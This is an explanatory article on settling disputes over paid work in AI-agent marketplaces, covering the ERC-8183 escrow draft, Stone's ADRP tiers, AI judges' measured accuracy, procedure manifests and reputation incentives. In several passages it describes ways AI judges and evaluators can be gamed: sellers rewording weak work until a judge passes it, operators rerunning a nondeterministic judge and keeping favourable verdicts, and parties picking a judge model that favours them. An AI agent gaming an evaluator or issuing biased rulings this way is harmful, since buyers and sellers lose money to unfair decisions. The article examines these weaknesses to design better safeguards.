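# Human adjudication of disputed AI-agent work: escalation, cost, incentives and accountability

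## What does a dispute in an AI-agent marketplace decide?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task largely by itself. It searches, calls other software, writes files and sometimes spends money. An agent marketplace is a service where people, firms or other agents hire agents for paid tasks. An agent's principal is the person or firm it buys or sells for. Buyers and sellers sometimes disagree about whether the work was worth its price, and someone has to decide who gets the money. In human adjudication, a person decides. These marketplaces are new, and most of their dispute rules exist only as drafts or in small services that have published no results.

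In the public discussion thread on *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for hiring agents, the operator of a service that sells Instagram business data mentions batch research jobs whose buyers want an independent check of row counts and completeness. In a hypothetical job of this kind, a coffee-machine maker's purchasing agent orders a list of 500 coffee roasters' Instagram accounts, each with an email address, for $60. The selling agent delivers 500 rows with no empty fields, but the buyer reads them and finds that 180 belong to cafés. The seller answers that all 180 advertise a house roast. The buyer replies that another firm roasts the coffee for them.

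### Where the money is

By this point neither side has the $60. It sits in escrow, which means that a third party or a program holds it until someone accepts the work or decides the dispute. ERC-8183 describes such a program for Ethereum, a public blockchain on which pieces of code called smart contracts can hold and pay out money. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed it in February, and it remains a draft. Each job has a client (the buyer), a provider (the seller) and an evaluator, the one party or program with the power to accept or reject the delivered work. The contract knows all three only as addresses, the blockchain's equivalent of account numbers. A job is always in one of six states:

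| State | Who has the money | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client | The two sides agree a price; the client pays it into escrow or cancels |
| Funded | Escrow | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | Escrow | The evaluator accepts or rejects the work |
| Completed | Provider, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | Client | Nothing |
| Expired | Client | Nothing |

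The client sets an expiry date when it creates the job. If the job's status is still "funded" or "submitted" when that date passes, anyone may trigger the refund. Before then, the client cannot take the $60 out of escrow alone, which protects a provider that has started work. The provider cannot release the money to itself either. It submits a 32-byte reference, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The list of roasters is stored elsewhere, and the basic contract does not check it.

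The outcome therefore depends entirely on the evaluator, which the draft allows to be a neutral third party, another smart contract or the client itself. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily", and the draft provides "No dispute resolution or arbitration". In their reference code, if the operator sets an evaluator's fee, the contract pays it out of the budget when the work is accepted but returns the whole budget to the client when the work is rejected. An evaluator with no other income from the job therefore has an incentive to approve the coffee list, because it is paid only if it does.

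### If the evaluator is wrong

A mistaken approval costs the buyer $60, while a mistaken rejection costs the seller $60 plus whatever it spent on the work. If the seller has already delivered the list, the buyer may end up with both the list and the money. An evaluator who never responds has the same effect as one who rejects the work, because the buyer is refunded automatically when the job expires. One operator of a reputation service complains in the forum thread that when an evaluator goes offline, jobs sit until the expiry date passes.

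Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the unchanged escrow on local test machines to see how it handles such errors, using the simple job of computing a document's hash. When the escrow accepted any verdict sent from the evaluator's address, it paid for all 12 wrong results and only 8 of 16 correct ones. These counts don't measure how often real evaluators err, because the researchers built the bad approvals and the silences into the test. The runs do show that the escrow did nothing to stop an error. When the researchers replaced the evaluator's verdict with a program that checked the hash, the escrow paid for no wrong results, but 8 of the 16 correct ones still went unpaid because the evaluator's operator controlled whether the check ran. Once the provider could start the check itself, the escrow paid for all 16.

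The draft allows the buyer to be the evaluator when a job has no third party, which makes one side the judge of its own case. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) offers some evidence of how this works, though only from a simulated market of 25 agents. Each buyer inspected the delivered work and then chose to pay between half and all of the agreed price, without seeing the benchmark score that measured the work's real quality. Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures but judged work in between poorly. For work that scored above zero but under half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Of the work that was objectively adequate, 14% earned less than 95% of the agreed price. The agents ran on small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 Nano, so stronger ones may judge better, but a buyer that gains from a harsh verdict would still have an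 incentive to give one.

Others have several models decide. One developer in the *ERC-8183* thread reported a trial in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek each examined a deliverable. Two confirmed it and one found the evidence insufficient. The score of 0.667 was below the 0.700 threshold, so the program rejected the job. With the developer's 0.60 threshold for low-stakes work, the program would have released the money. The developer concedes that nobody has calibrated these thresholds against data.

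Participants in the thread argued about whether a rejection should be final. A defender of the draft said the provider should revise before submitting, because it can show its work, get feedback and improve it while the job is funded, and it commits to its best effort when it submits. A developer of a competing escrow system objected that a general standard should not force one model of commitment on everybody, since some buyers will want to reject one provider and pass the same job to another. Both were discussing second chances, for the seller or for the buyer's project, and neither proposed a way to correct an evaluator's bad decision for the party it wronged.

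The draft allows the evaluator to be a smart contract that gathers outside information before it acts. A marketplace can therefore place a whole procedure behind that single address, including one in which software passes hard cases to people. The procedure only has to finish before the job expires. The contract offers no way to move the money again after acceptance, rejection or expiry.

### Three questions in one dispute

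"Did the seller do the job?" covers at least three separate matters, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One question is whether anything arrived, which is usually the easiest to settle, though a status field alone isn't always enough. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes a simulated escrow dispute over a parcel marked "delivered". The carrier's record showed that the parcel had gone to the wrong address and was being returned, and the buyer's and seller's tracking numbers did not match. The escrow agent had these conflicting records but left the money on hold instead of refunding the buyer. In the coffee case, nobody disputes that 500 rows arrived.

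A dispute may also decide whether the agent did what it claims to have done. For example, it may claim to have copied addresses from 500 Instagram pages when it made some of them up. A signed log can provide much of the evidence. The software writes an entry for each action, and each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing any entry breaks the chain from there on. A digital signature ties the record to a key. Anyone with a copy can recompute the hashes and confirm that the recorded events are in their original order. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents' principals, builds on such logs.

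The remaining question, and the one the coffee firm cares about, is whether the result is what it asked for. Stone's central argument is that earlier designs for agent commerce wrongly treated a valid log as proof of satisfactory work. The log may prove that the agent opened the page of each of the 180 cafés, found the words "house roast" and added the café to the list. The parties disagree about whether such a café is a coffee roaster, which depends on the brief and on what the buyer could reasonably expect from it. More detailed logging would add facts about the agent's conduct that neither party disputes.

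Sun and colleagues give a short proof of a similar point about the payment record. ERC-8183 lets a provider submit a reference that need not be tied to the content of the work. Two jobs, one done properly and one not, can therefore produce identical records, with the same reference, approval and payment. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether the approval was wrong. The researchers note that this ambiguity goes away if the parties fixed a condition that a program can test before work started, and the record binds the approval to that test and to the delivered file. Such conditions are called acceptance criteria. One example is "The file has 500 rows and every row has an email address", which the coffee list passes.

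Even very simple tasks leave room for argument about what the criteria demand. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues gave eight document-hashing tasks to each of eight language models. The tools returned the correct hash in all 64 attempts, but only 55 final answers followed the strict submission format. The other nine contained the correct hash in the wrong format. If a buyer's software could not read those answers, the buyer could object to paying for them, and the seller could object to not being paid for a correct hash.

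### Who can be a party

Under Stone's draft, the parties to a dispute are always the two principals, so the agents in the coffee case are not parties. This is consistent with how American agency law and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treat software, as an instrument of its user. An agent that notices something wrong may raise a flag, but the flag binds nobody. Only the agent's principal, or someone the principal has appointed, can file a claim and pay the fee.

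*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) takes the opposite position, that agents should hold assets, make binding agreements and trade as the economic equals of people. Xu grants that agents currently have no legal identity and cannot be sued, and proposes that the escrow contract decide disputes and enforce the result. In Xu's example, one agent computes something for another and submits a cryptographic proof, which the contract checks before it pays. This works because the proof settles the question. No such proof exists for the list of roasters, so the contract would have to rely on an evaluator again. Stone's rule is more practical for disputes of this sort, because a ruling needs someone who can explain what the brief meant and who still has something to lose after the job is over.

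Online markets have long relied on reputation to discourage cheating, since a seller with a good record gets more work. Reputation is a weaker deterrent when a seller can drop its name and return under a new one. Ethereum's companion standard for identity and reputation, *ERC-8004*, represents each agent as a token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) calls this a protocol identity. An economic identity would tie the record to a person or firm that bears the consequences.

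Gatta and colleagues model when reputation fails to keep a seller honest. Let *v* be the volume of business that a seller's reputation brings in during one period, *f* the share of it that an honest seller earns as its fee, *θ* the share that a cheat can take, and *κ* the cost of starting again. Over that period alone, cheating is more profitable than honesty when (*θ* − *f*)*v* > *κ*. With their baseline values (*θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *κ* = 0.05), a seller reaches that point at about 8% of the largest possible volume.

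An honest seller also keeps earning fees, which may deter it from cheating. Let *β* be the weight that a seller gives to income one period later. If reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes cheating *more* tempting when *θ* exceeds *f*/(1 − *β*), roughly the value of an endless run of fees. At *β* = 0.9 that value is 0.6, below *θ* = 0.7, so the best-regarded sellers have the most to gain by cheating. At *β* = 0.95 it is 1.2, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. These figures are illustrative and nobody has measured them in a real market, but they show that the effect of reputation depends heavily on whether the seller plans to stay.

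The record may be worth little. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues on three blockchains, where more than 98% of the feedback entries in ERC-8004 registries had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median cost of posting an entry was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain. If a coffee firm left a truthful bad review, the seller could dilute it with other entries for very little money.

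The usual substitute is a stake, a deposit of money or tokens that the seller can lose. Slashing means taking some or all of that deposit as a penalty. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake generally leaves fewer situations in which cheating is profitable, though it also ties up honest sellers' capital. One contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread would have evaluators post a stake too. But someone has to rule that a deposit's owner did wrong before it can be slashed, and in the coffee case that is the point in dispute. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes an arrangement that provides for such a ruling. The seller posts a stake before starting, and the work counts as good unless the buyer challenges it in time and posts a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the seller gets its money or loses its stake.

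People on such a panel could read the brief, look at a dozen of the cafés and reach a sensible view, perhaps that the seller should get part of the price. Stone's draft gives human arbitrators 24 hours to do this. It sets the minimum fee to bring a case at $50, refundable only to the side that wins, while the whole coffee job cost $60. The arbitrators may also be careless, biased or bribed, just as the evaluator might have been, so Stone recommends that an independent panel re-examine a random sample of their rulings.

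## Which disputes can software settle, and which need a person?

The minimum fee for human arbitration in Stone's draft is most of the price of the coffee list, so a marketplace has good reason to let software decide whatever it can. Software is well suited to checking whether a digital signature is valid, whether a file arrived before the deadline and opens in the agreed format, and whether any delivered code passes the tests that the parties chose beforehand. These checks are deterministic, meaning that anyone who runs one on the same file gets the same answer. In the coffee case, a few lines of code can confirm that the list has 500 rows with an email address in each.

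Checking a requirement such as "each profile presents the business as a coffee roaster" involves reading the profiles. An AI judge, a language model used to decide whether work meets its specification, can do this. It opens each profile, applies a rubric (a written list of requirements with instructions for scoring them) and returns a verdict of pass or fail.

The remaining disputes are about what the parties meant or could fairly expect, such as whether the 180 cafés count as roasters. A person can ask both sides and weigh their replies. A model can try to do the same, but the evidence on how well it does so is mixed.

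Stone's draft divides disputes into two classes. A program decides "cryptographic" disputes, such as those over a broken log or an agent whose authority to spend had expired, and the draft forbids arbitration of them. Arbitrators, who may be people or AI models, decide "semantic" disputes, which concern poor quality, an ambiguous brief, or work that meets its formal criteria but doesn't suit the buyer's purpose. Software can settle a dispute over a missed deadline if the parties wrote the deadline into the order. Otherwise, the dispute goes to arbitrators.

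### Moving a case by rewording the brief

A buyer can often change who decides a dispute by changing one acceptance criterion. These are three ways to order the same list:

| Acceptance criterion | Who can decide | What the parties can still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Every account appears in the attached register of roasting firms | A program | Very little |
| The profile or its last 20 posts show that the business roasts its own coffee | An AI judge | Whether a photo of a sack of beans is enough |
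| The accounts belong to firms that might buy our machines | A person | Almost everything |

The register makes the dispute easy to settle, but it may also make the list worse, because it leaves out every roaster that opened last month.

Stone's format for acceptance criteria allows text patterns, data formats and small test programs. It also has a label, "human_review_required", for work that the buyer doesn't want software to assess. Despite the label's name, the draft sends these cases to its middle tier, where a panel of AI arbitrators decides unless the job is worth more than $1,000. Two other rules conflict in the coffee case, where the list passes its checks but the buyer has no use for 180 of its rows. One rule resolves a dispute automatically if the work passes every check, while the other requires arbitration for a claim that compliant work is unfit for its purpose.

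Few buyers will write such checks by hand, so Stone requires marketplaces to supply a tool that turns plain English into checks. Stone predicts that without a good tool, software would settle fewer than half of disputes and the system would not pay for itself on jobs under $10.

A test on betting questions suggests that software would struggle to spot a troublesome brief before work starts. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. Half of the markets were later disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked out the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that most disputes came from later events and conflicting reports, not from the wording. Wording does cause some disputes, though. In one market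 with more than $200 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, and he then appeared in a dark jacket and trousers that only some traders considered a suit. A brief for freelance work is probably more like that market than like a typical bet.

### Agreeing on the judge in advance

If an AI judge is going to decide, the parties can at least agree beforehand on how it will do so. A developer posting as adpoe proposed a way to do this in *RFC*, a request for comments on an Ethereum developers' forum in 2026. Before work begins, buyer and seller sign a "procedure manifest" that fixes the following:

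- the requirements, as a rubric that a model can apply
- the judge: which model or models, the exact prompts, the number of runs and the way to combine the results
- the evidence that each side may submit
- the default rule, which decides who wins if the answer is unclear
- the remedy, meaning where the money goes after each possible result

A program checks the manifest when the parties make the contract. If anything is missing, the contract cannot use this form of arbitration. The manifest could sit behind the evaluator address in an ERC-8183 escrow. Both sides can also run the judge themselves before they quarrel, and adpoe hopes this would settle most disputes.

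The draft's worked example was the delivery of a website. Three AI judges each assessed every requirement five times, and each run returned a pass or a fail with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each judge's answer was the majority result of its five runs, and the panel's answer was the majority of the three judges' answers. The site needed 80 points out of 100 to pass. If confidence in a requirement fell below 0.7, the default rule applied, which in this example favoured the buyer.

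A contributor called chugarchugarr found that, under these rules, the same money could go to either side. Suppose the panel is assessing a requirement worth 25 points, and the site meets all the others. Judge 1 returns three passes and two fails, with confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. Judge 2 passes the work five times and judge 3 fails it five times, all with confidence 0.99. Judge 1 passes the work by majority, and so does the panel.

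The draft did not specify how to combine judge 1's five confidence scores. Their average is 0.81, which clears the threshold, so the pass stands, the site scores 100 and the seller gets the money. Their median is 0.69, which does not clear it, so the default rule deducts the 25 points, the site scores 75 and the buyer gets a refund. The models' outputs are the same in both cases, so better models would not have fixed the problem.

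In reply, adpoe rewrote the rules so that confidence stays in the record but no longer affects the result. All the judges on a panel must now agree. If they don't, the requirement is "unresolved" and the rule on burden of proof decides who loses it. Judges 2 and 3 disagree in the counterexample, so every program that follows the new rules has to reach "unresolved". The result used to depend on how the program happened to be written. It now depends on a contract term, which adpoe advises parties to negotiate as carefully as the price. The revision doesn't establish whether the website was any good. Adpoe also accepts the narrower claim that a valid manifest proves the procedure is complete, not that it is fair, since two parties can agree to a bad rubric.

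### Asking the same judge twice

One practitioner in the thread doubted that running the judge early would prevent many real disputes. They had used an AI judge to accept or reject deliveries under a contract, with the model version fixed and the temperature (which controls randomness in the output) set to zero. About 4% of verdicts still changed on a rerun, mostly in borderline cases with half-met requirements, which are the ones people dispute. The model's stated confidence was not a reliable guide to which verdicts would change, since it was 0.9 on items that flipped on the next run. This is one person's report, and it does not include the number of cases.

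Another contributor explained that a company hosting a model processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change which word the model produces. Software can prevent this, but it cuts the number of requests a machine can handle by a third or more. On this contributor's review service, reruns of borderline cases mostly changed the confidence score and the number of problems listed, while the approve-or-reject verdict was far more stable.

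Wen and colleagues have firmer numbers from asking each of five models three times about 259 disputed Polymarket questions. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave the same answer all three times on about 96% of the questions, DeepSeek V3.1 on 88% and GPT-4o on 64%. The models could search the web, so some of the changes may reflect different search results. Even so, the choice of model made a large difference, and the practitioner's 4% looks close to the rate at which the two most consistent models changed their answers.

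A judge whose verdicts vary between runs also gives its operator a way to cheat. A forum member asked what would stop the operator from running it 20 times and submitting the five most favourable results, all of them genuine. The fix under discussion in September would give every authorised run an identifier before any result exists. Each identifier would allow one completed verdict, with another attempt only after a technical failure. Chugarchugarr objected that a hosting company could still sign two results for one identifier, or the operator could hide a bad result and report a timeout. The company would therefore have to sign a receipt when it accepted the request, then record one final outcome that both parties could check. If the parties instead run the judge on their own machines, with software that always gives the same output for the same input, repeating the run gives the operator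 no advantage.

Fixing a model's version also fails if the company withdraws the model before the dispute arises. The revised manifest must therefore name a fallback.

### How accurate are AI judges on disputed work?

Most published accuracy figures cover all cases, including many that nobody would dispute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a test by the blockchain firm Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o decided the outcomes of 1,660 Polymarket questions. It was right on 89.3% of all the questions and 99.7% of those about sports. The answers that people supply to UMA, the service Polymarket uses to settle its markets, were right 98.2% of the time. A marketplace with many simple questions would therefore report high accuracy even if its judge did badly on the few that people dispute.

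*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) allows a rough estimate of this selection effect. Kota gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another betting market. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text, GPT-4o in its tables). Their majority answer was right 82.9% of the time. It was right on 88.3% of the 978 questions where the models were unanimous, but on only 57.8% of the other 211, which is not much better than chance.

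Let *h* be the share of hard cases, *a* the judge's accuracy on easy cases and *b* its accuracy on hard ones. Suppose that a hard case is *r* times as likely to end in a dispute. Then

accuracy on disputed cases = [(1 − *h*)*a* + *rhb*] / [(1 − *h*) + *rh*].

If the split questions stand in for hard cases, *h* is 0.177, *a* is 0.883 and *b* is 0.578. With *r* = 10, accuracy falls from 82.9% to about 67%, and with *r* = 50 to about 60%. Nobody has measured *r* in an agent marketplace, and a disagreement between models is not the same as a dispute between a buyer and a seller.

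On Kota's questions, adpoe's unanimity rule would have marked 18% as unresolved, but it would have passed 114 of the panel's 203 wrong answers as settled because they were unanimous. The models' average confidence helped to find those errors, since unanimous answers were right 97.9% of the time when confidence was high and 75.4% when it was low. Among split answers, confidence made almost no difference to accuracy, which fits the practitioner's experience with borderline cases.

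Results from real disputes on Polymarket are more favourable. On Wen and colleagues' 259 disputed questions, the three best models matched the final outcome 88% to 90% of the time, so the selection effect may be much smaller than the estimate from Kota's data. But the researchers treated the official outcome as correct, even where token holders had voted on a matter of opinion. Some questions had probably also become easier by the time the models saw them. In the paper's typical sequence, someone proposes an outcome, someone disputes it, and a new proposal then stands. Waiting for more news can help settle a question about an event, but not a question of classification, such as whether a café is a roaster.

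Expert-graded work is a closer match for what agents sell, and the results there vary with the task:

- *BenGER* (2026) tested an AI judge on answers to German law problems. Its average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. The reviewers themselves differed by 23.9 points on a typical answer, so the model was well within the range of human opinion.
- *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared AI judges with three human annotators on analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. The judges were consistent, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33).
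- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge marked answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. In a marketplace, most of that judge's mistakes would cost sellers money.

Measuring an AI judge against people is hard when the people disagree. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied this problem in three sets of rated programming work. They used a measure of agreement that is 1 when ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. In one set, three people rated each summary of computer code. On the summaries whose content divided the raters most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero, so the model seemed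 to be better than people.

He and colleagues then replaced the model with a human rater, who showed about the same advantage. When researchers select items because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters will look unreliable, and almost any outsider will look good by comparison. Over all the Java summaries, people did better than the models. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on content, while a human rater compared with the rest of the panel scored 0.84. These newer models showed no consistent gain over the judges in the original studies.

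On matters of taste, one extra person may be no closer to the general view than a model is, which complicates the case for sending contested work to a person. The researchers also examined commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change. On the messages whose explanations divided six raters most, the three newer models scored 0.50 to 0.56, and a human rater scored 0.57. A human adjudicator who can question the parties might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

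Some designs leave the decision to an AI even after a party objects. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a challenger post a stake and write a counter-argument, after which the AI judge decides again. The challenger loses the stake if the verdict stands. It is doubtful whether reconsidering of this kind helps. In another part of Kota's experiment, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. They changed 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right.

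Kota reports that this debating version was right only 76% of the time and blames persuasive but mistaken arguments. But reading those arguments led to a net loss of only two correct answers, which cannot explain a drop of almost seven percentage points. The models in that version were already less accurate before they read each other's reasoning, so the drop probably has another cause, perhaps the different prompts. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a model to correct itself when a party argues with it.

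### Writing for the judge

A procedure manifest shows the seller the judge's exact prompts and lets the seller run the judge before delivering. An honest seller can use this to find and fix faults, but a dishonest one can keep rewording poor work until it passes. Chugarchugarr raised this objection in the *RFC* thread and recommended that designers attack their own manifests by looking for work that satisfies the judge but not the purpose of the contract.

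Even a strict judge may offer limited protection, because an agent can produce 20 drafts for very little money. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepted about 3% of the answers that people had rejected. As an illustration, if each draft of a bad deliverable had an independent 3% chance of passing, a seller who submitted 20 would get at least one accepted almost half the time. The real chance could be lower because drafts resemble each other, or higher if the seller learned from each rejection.

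AI-written work, which makes up most of the work in an agent marketplace, may be harder to judge even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace a human grader when the solutions were written by people, but failed when they were written by language models. The correlation between its scores and human scores for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The study had only five reviewers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

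A party can also gain an advantage earlier, by choosing the judge.

### What Kleros has found

Kleros is a blockchain service that selects jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens. In an update on its 2025 work, Kleros reported opening an Automated Curation Court, with rules and fees adapted for AI jurors, and running test cases there. It also reported asking language models to decide past and current cases so that it could compare the models with human jurors. The update gives no figures for either experiment.

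*The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, reports a separate comparison between AI models and human jurors. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, who wrote the article, all work for or help to run Kleros. They used 99 real disputes that human jurors had already decided between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The disputes concerned matters such as failed transfers and withdrawals that customers said they had not authorised. The models received the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors.

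ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The paper reports that Claude's total was closer to the jurors', but it doesn't give the jurors' total or how often either model agreed with them on individual cases. A closer total doesn't show that Claude agreed with the jurors more often, because they could have ruled for different customers.

They then replaced Opus 4.7 with the next version, Opus 4.8. The two agreed on 88 of the 99 cases, only three more than the 85 on which a program that always ruled for the company would have agreed with Opus 4.7. Ten of the 11 changes favoured the company, and its share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. In one of those ten, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been inactive since 2022, and Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated the charge as probable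 fraud. Opus 4.8 found the company's defence weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

A company that knew of this difference would have a reason to name Opus 4.8 in its contracts, and a consumer group would have a reason to object. The Wolters Kluwer article suggests disclosing which model decides, letting parties challenge the choice, and using panels of several models, perhaps dozens, so that their biases average out. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, but Kota's three models were often wrong on the same cases. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The three models' majority vote was right 83% of the time, compared with about 91% if their errors had been independent.

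## How does a case move from automatic checks to human adjudicators?

A marketplace that uses human adjudicators for some disputes needs a rule for choosing which ones. Designers usually arrange the procedure in tiers, each with its own decider, cost and time limit. Escalation means passing an undecided or contested case to a higher tier.

Stone's draft, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP), sets out such a procedure, from an agent's first complaint to a ruling by people. It has little official standing. Stone submitted it for one company, SwarmSync.AI, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards but accepts drafts from anyone. Stone labelled the April version a candidate standard, but the September revision is an independent submission for information only. The draft lapses in March 2027.

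Much of the design came out of a brainstorming session among AI agents on April 25, 2026, the same date as the first version. Two of those agents, both language models, doubted that buyers would write good enough acceptance criteria. One guessed that a typical order has a 25% chance of including them, and the other guessed 35% to 45%. The draft also gives figures for disputes on Kleros and several commercial platforms but cites no source for them, so they don't support its thresholds.

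### From a flag to a claim

Before any dispute arises, each principal signs an "arbitration mandate", which names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and the value limits of the tiers. A principal may replace its mandate at any time, but the new terms don't apply to jobs already under way, so a seller can't switch to a friendlier pool after the buyer complains.

Suppose the coffee firm's purchasing agent reads the delivered list and notices the cafés. It can send its principal a flag, a signed message of at most one kilobyte, which expires if nobody at the firm responds. The firm has 72 hours to act on a flag in the AI tier and 14 days in the human tier. The same limits apply to disputing the delivery, so in the AI tier a flag raised 70 hours after delivery would seem to leave the firm only two hours. If the firm makes no claim before the period ends, the delivery normally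 counts as approved and the seller gets the money.

The firm can file a claim with or without a flag. It pays the fee, picks one of nine claim codes and explains the complaint in up to 4,096 characters. The escrow then holds the money until the case ends. Software compares the claim code with the evidence and must reclassify or reject a claim that doesn't match, because a buyer might file a quality complaint as a broken log in the hope of an automatic refund.

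A program settles the claims that Stone classes as cryptographic, and the rest go to arbitrators in one of two tiers:

| | AI tier | Human tier |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job | Up to $1,000 | No upper limit |
| Time to dispute the delivery | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Time for the arbitrators to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Who decides | A panel of AI arbitrators | A panel of vetted people, with optional legal review |
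| Escrow hold | 7 days | 21 days |

A job's tier depends on its label and its price. The parties choose the label when they make the deal, but software moves a job from the AI tier to the human tier if it is worth more than $1,000. The rules seem to let the parties put a smaller job in the human tier from the start, though the coffee firm would then face the $50 minimum fee. The bottom tier, for exchanges that complete at once, has no dispute window and no value limit, so a $10,000 purchase with that label gets no hearing.

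### Choosing the panel and counting its votes

The draft requires a verifiable random function to select the arbitrators from the pool, so neither party picks them. The function combines a hash of the buyer's claim with a secret key to produce a number that looks random and a proof that others can check. The number determines which arbitrators are selected. Changing even a comma in the claim changes the hash, but without the key the buyer can't predict which wording would give it a panel it likes. The draft has a registry announce the panel but doesn't state who holds the key, and whoever does could help a favoured buyer find such a wording.

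The voting rule is unclear. The draft describes each panel as "3 of 5" but requires four votes out of five to override, which presumably means to set aside the result that the agent's log supports. A buyer might therefore be denied a refund even if three of the five arbitrators favour one. The rules on appeals describe the original panel as having only three members, which would make four votes impossible.

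Requiring more votes for a refund protects honest sellers but denies refunds to more of the buyers who deserve them. If each of five arbitrators independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time, a simple majority grants a refund to about 84% of buyers who deserve one and 16% of those who don't. If a refund takes four votes, those figures fall to 53% and 3%, so nearly half of the buyers with a good case lose. AI arbitrators may also share mistakes, as Kota's models did, which would make undeserved refunds more common than this calculation suggests.

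The draft contradicts itself about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. Its table of time limits gives the buyer a refund, but its text forbids letting a missed deadline silently decide the case and recommends that the escrow keep the money while a new panel takes over. Stone's reason is sound, because under an automatic refund a buyer with a weak case could win by overloading the arbitrators. But the recommended rule would be hard to implement behind an ERC-8183 evaluator address, because the job could expire while the new panel was still reviewing the evidence.

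When a panel rules, it can release the payment, refund it or split it. The ruling leaves the agent's original log unchanged, and payment software follows the latest valid ruling. Later panels must look up earlier rulings on similar briefs and either cite them or explain why the new case differs.

### A hotel in the wrong Portland

Stone's worked example begins with a small firm sending an agent to book a hotel room for $250. The brief asks for Portland without naming a state. The firm means Portland, Oregon, but the agent books a room in Portland, Maine.

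1. The agent raises a flag and attaches the booking confirmation.
2. Someone at the firm reads the flag within 72 hours and agrees that the booking is wrong.
3. The firm files a claim and pays a $25 fee, 10% of the price.
4. The random draw assigns a panel from the AI pool.
5. The firm submits its brief and the log of the agent's reasoning. The operator on the hotel's side points out that the order contained no acceptance criteria at all.
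6. The panel finds that the brief was ambiguous, that the agent's choice was reasonable and that the firm nevertheless meant Oregon. It splits the money 70/30 in the buyer's favour.
7. The escrow pays $175 to the firm and $75 to the hotel's side.

The fee rules don't cover partial wins, so the example treats the firm as having lost with a point worth raising. The firm forfeits half of its fee and gets $12.50 back. In total, it has paid $275 and recovered $187.50, a net loss of $87.50, and it still has no room in Oregon.

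The split is hard to defend on the facts given. The agent that chose Maine was working for the buyer, and the hotel supplied the room the agent booked. Under Stone's draft, an agent is an instrument of its principal, so this would be the buyer's mistake, yet the hotel's side loses 70% of the price. The panel might have had a good reason, such as the hotel being able to resell the room easily, but the example doesn't mention one.

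De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) describe a similar purchase in *RAILS*, a paper from the company Evolutionairy AI that proposes a protocol for deciding whether an agent's work has earned its payment. A shopping agent has to buy a 100-watt laptop charger but orders the 65-watt version for $45, and the merchant ships what the agent ordered. The protocol assigns the fault to the buyer's agent but still instructs the payment network to hold the payment and prepare to reverse it. In both examples, the buyer's own agent misunderstands the buyer, and a panel needs to know who should pay for such a mistake before it can choose a percentage.

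The Portland case never reaches a human arbitrator because the booking cost less than $1,000, and the draft reserves its pool of human arbitrators for the tier above. Stone describes the AI panels as a model plus a "curated checker" but doesn't define the checker.

### Is a cheap dispute an easy one?

A value limit is a reasonable way to control losses, since a wrong ruling on a $50,000 job does more damage than one on a $50 job, but it is a poor measure of difficulty. The Portland dispute depends on an unstated intention and on whose job it was to ask about the state, while a $5,000 dispute may only require checking whether a file contains duplicate rows.

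Both considerations fit into one condition. Let *V* be the amount in dispute, *e*<sub>A</sub> the chance that the AI panel rules wrongly, *e*<sub>H</sub> the same chance for a human panel, and *c* the extra cost of the human hearing. If a wrong ruling costs the wronged party the whole amount, a human hearing is worth its cost when

(*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>H</sub>)*V* > *c*.
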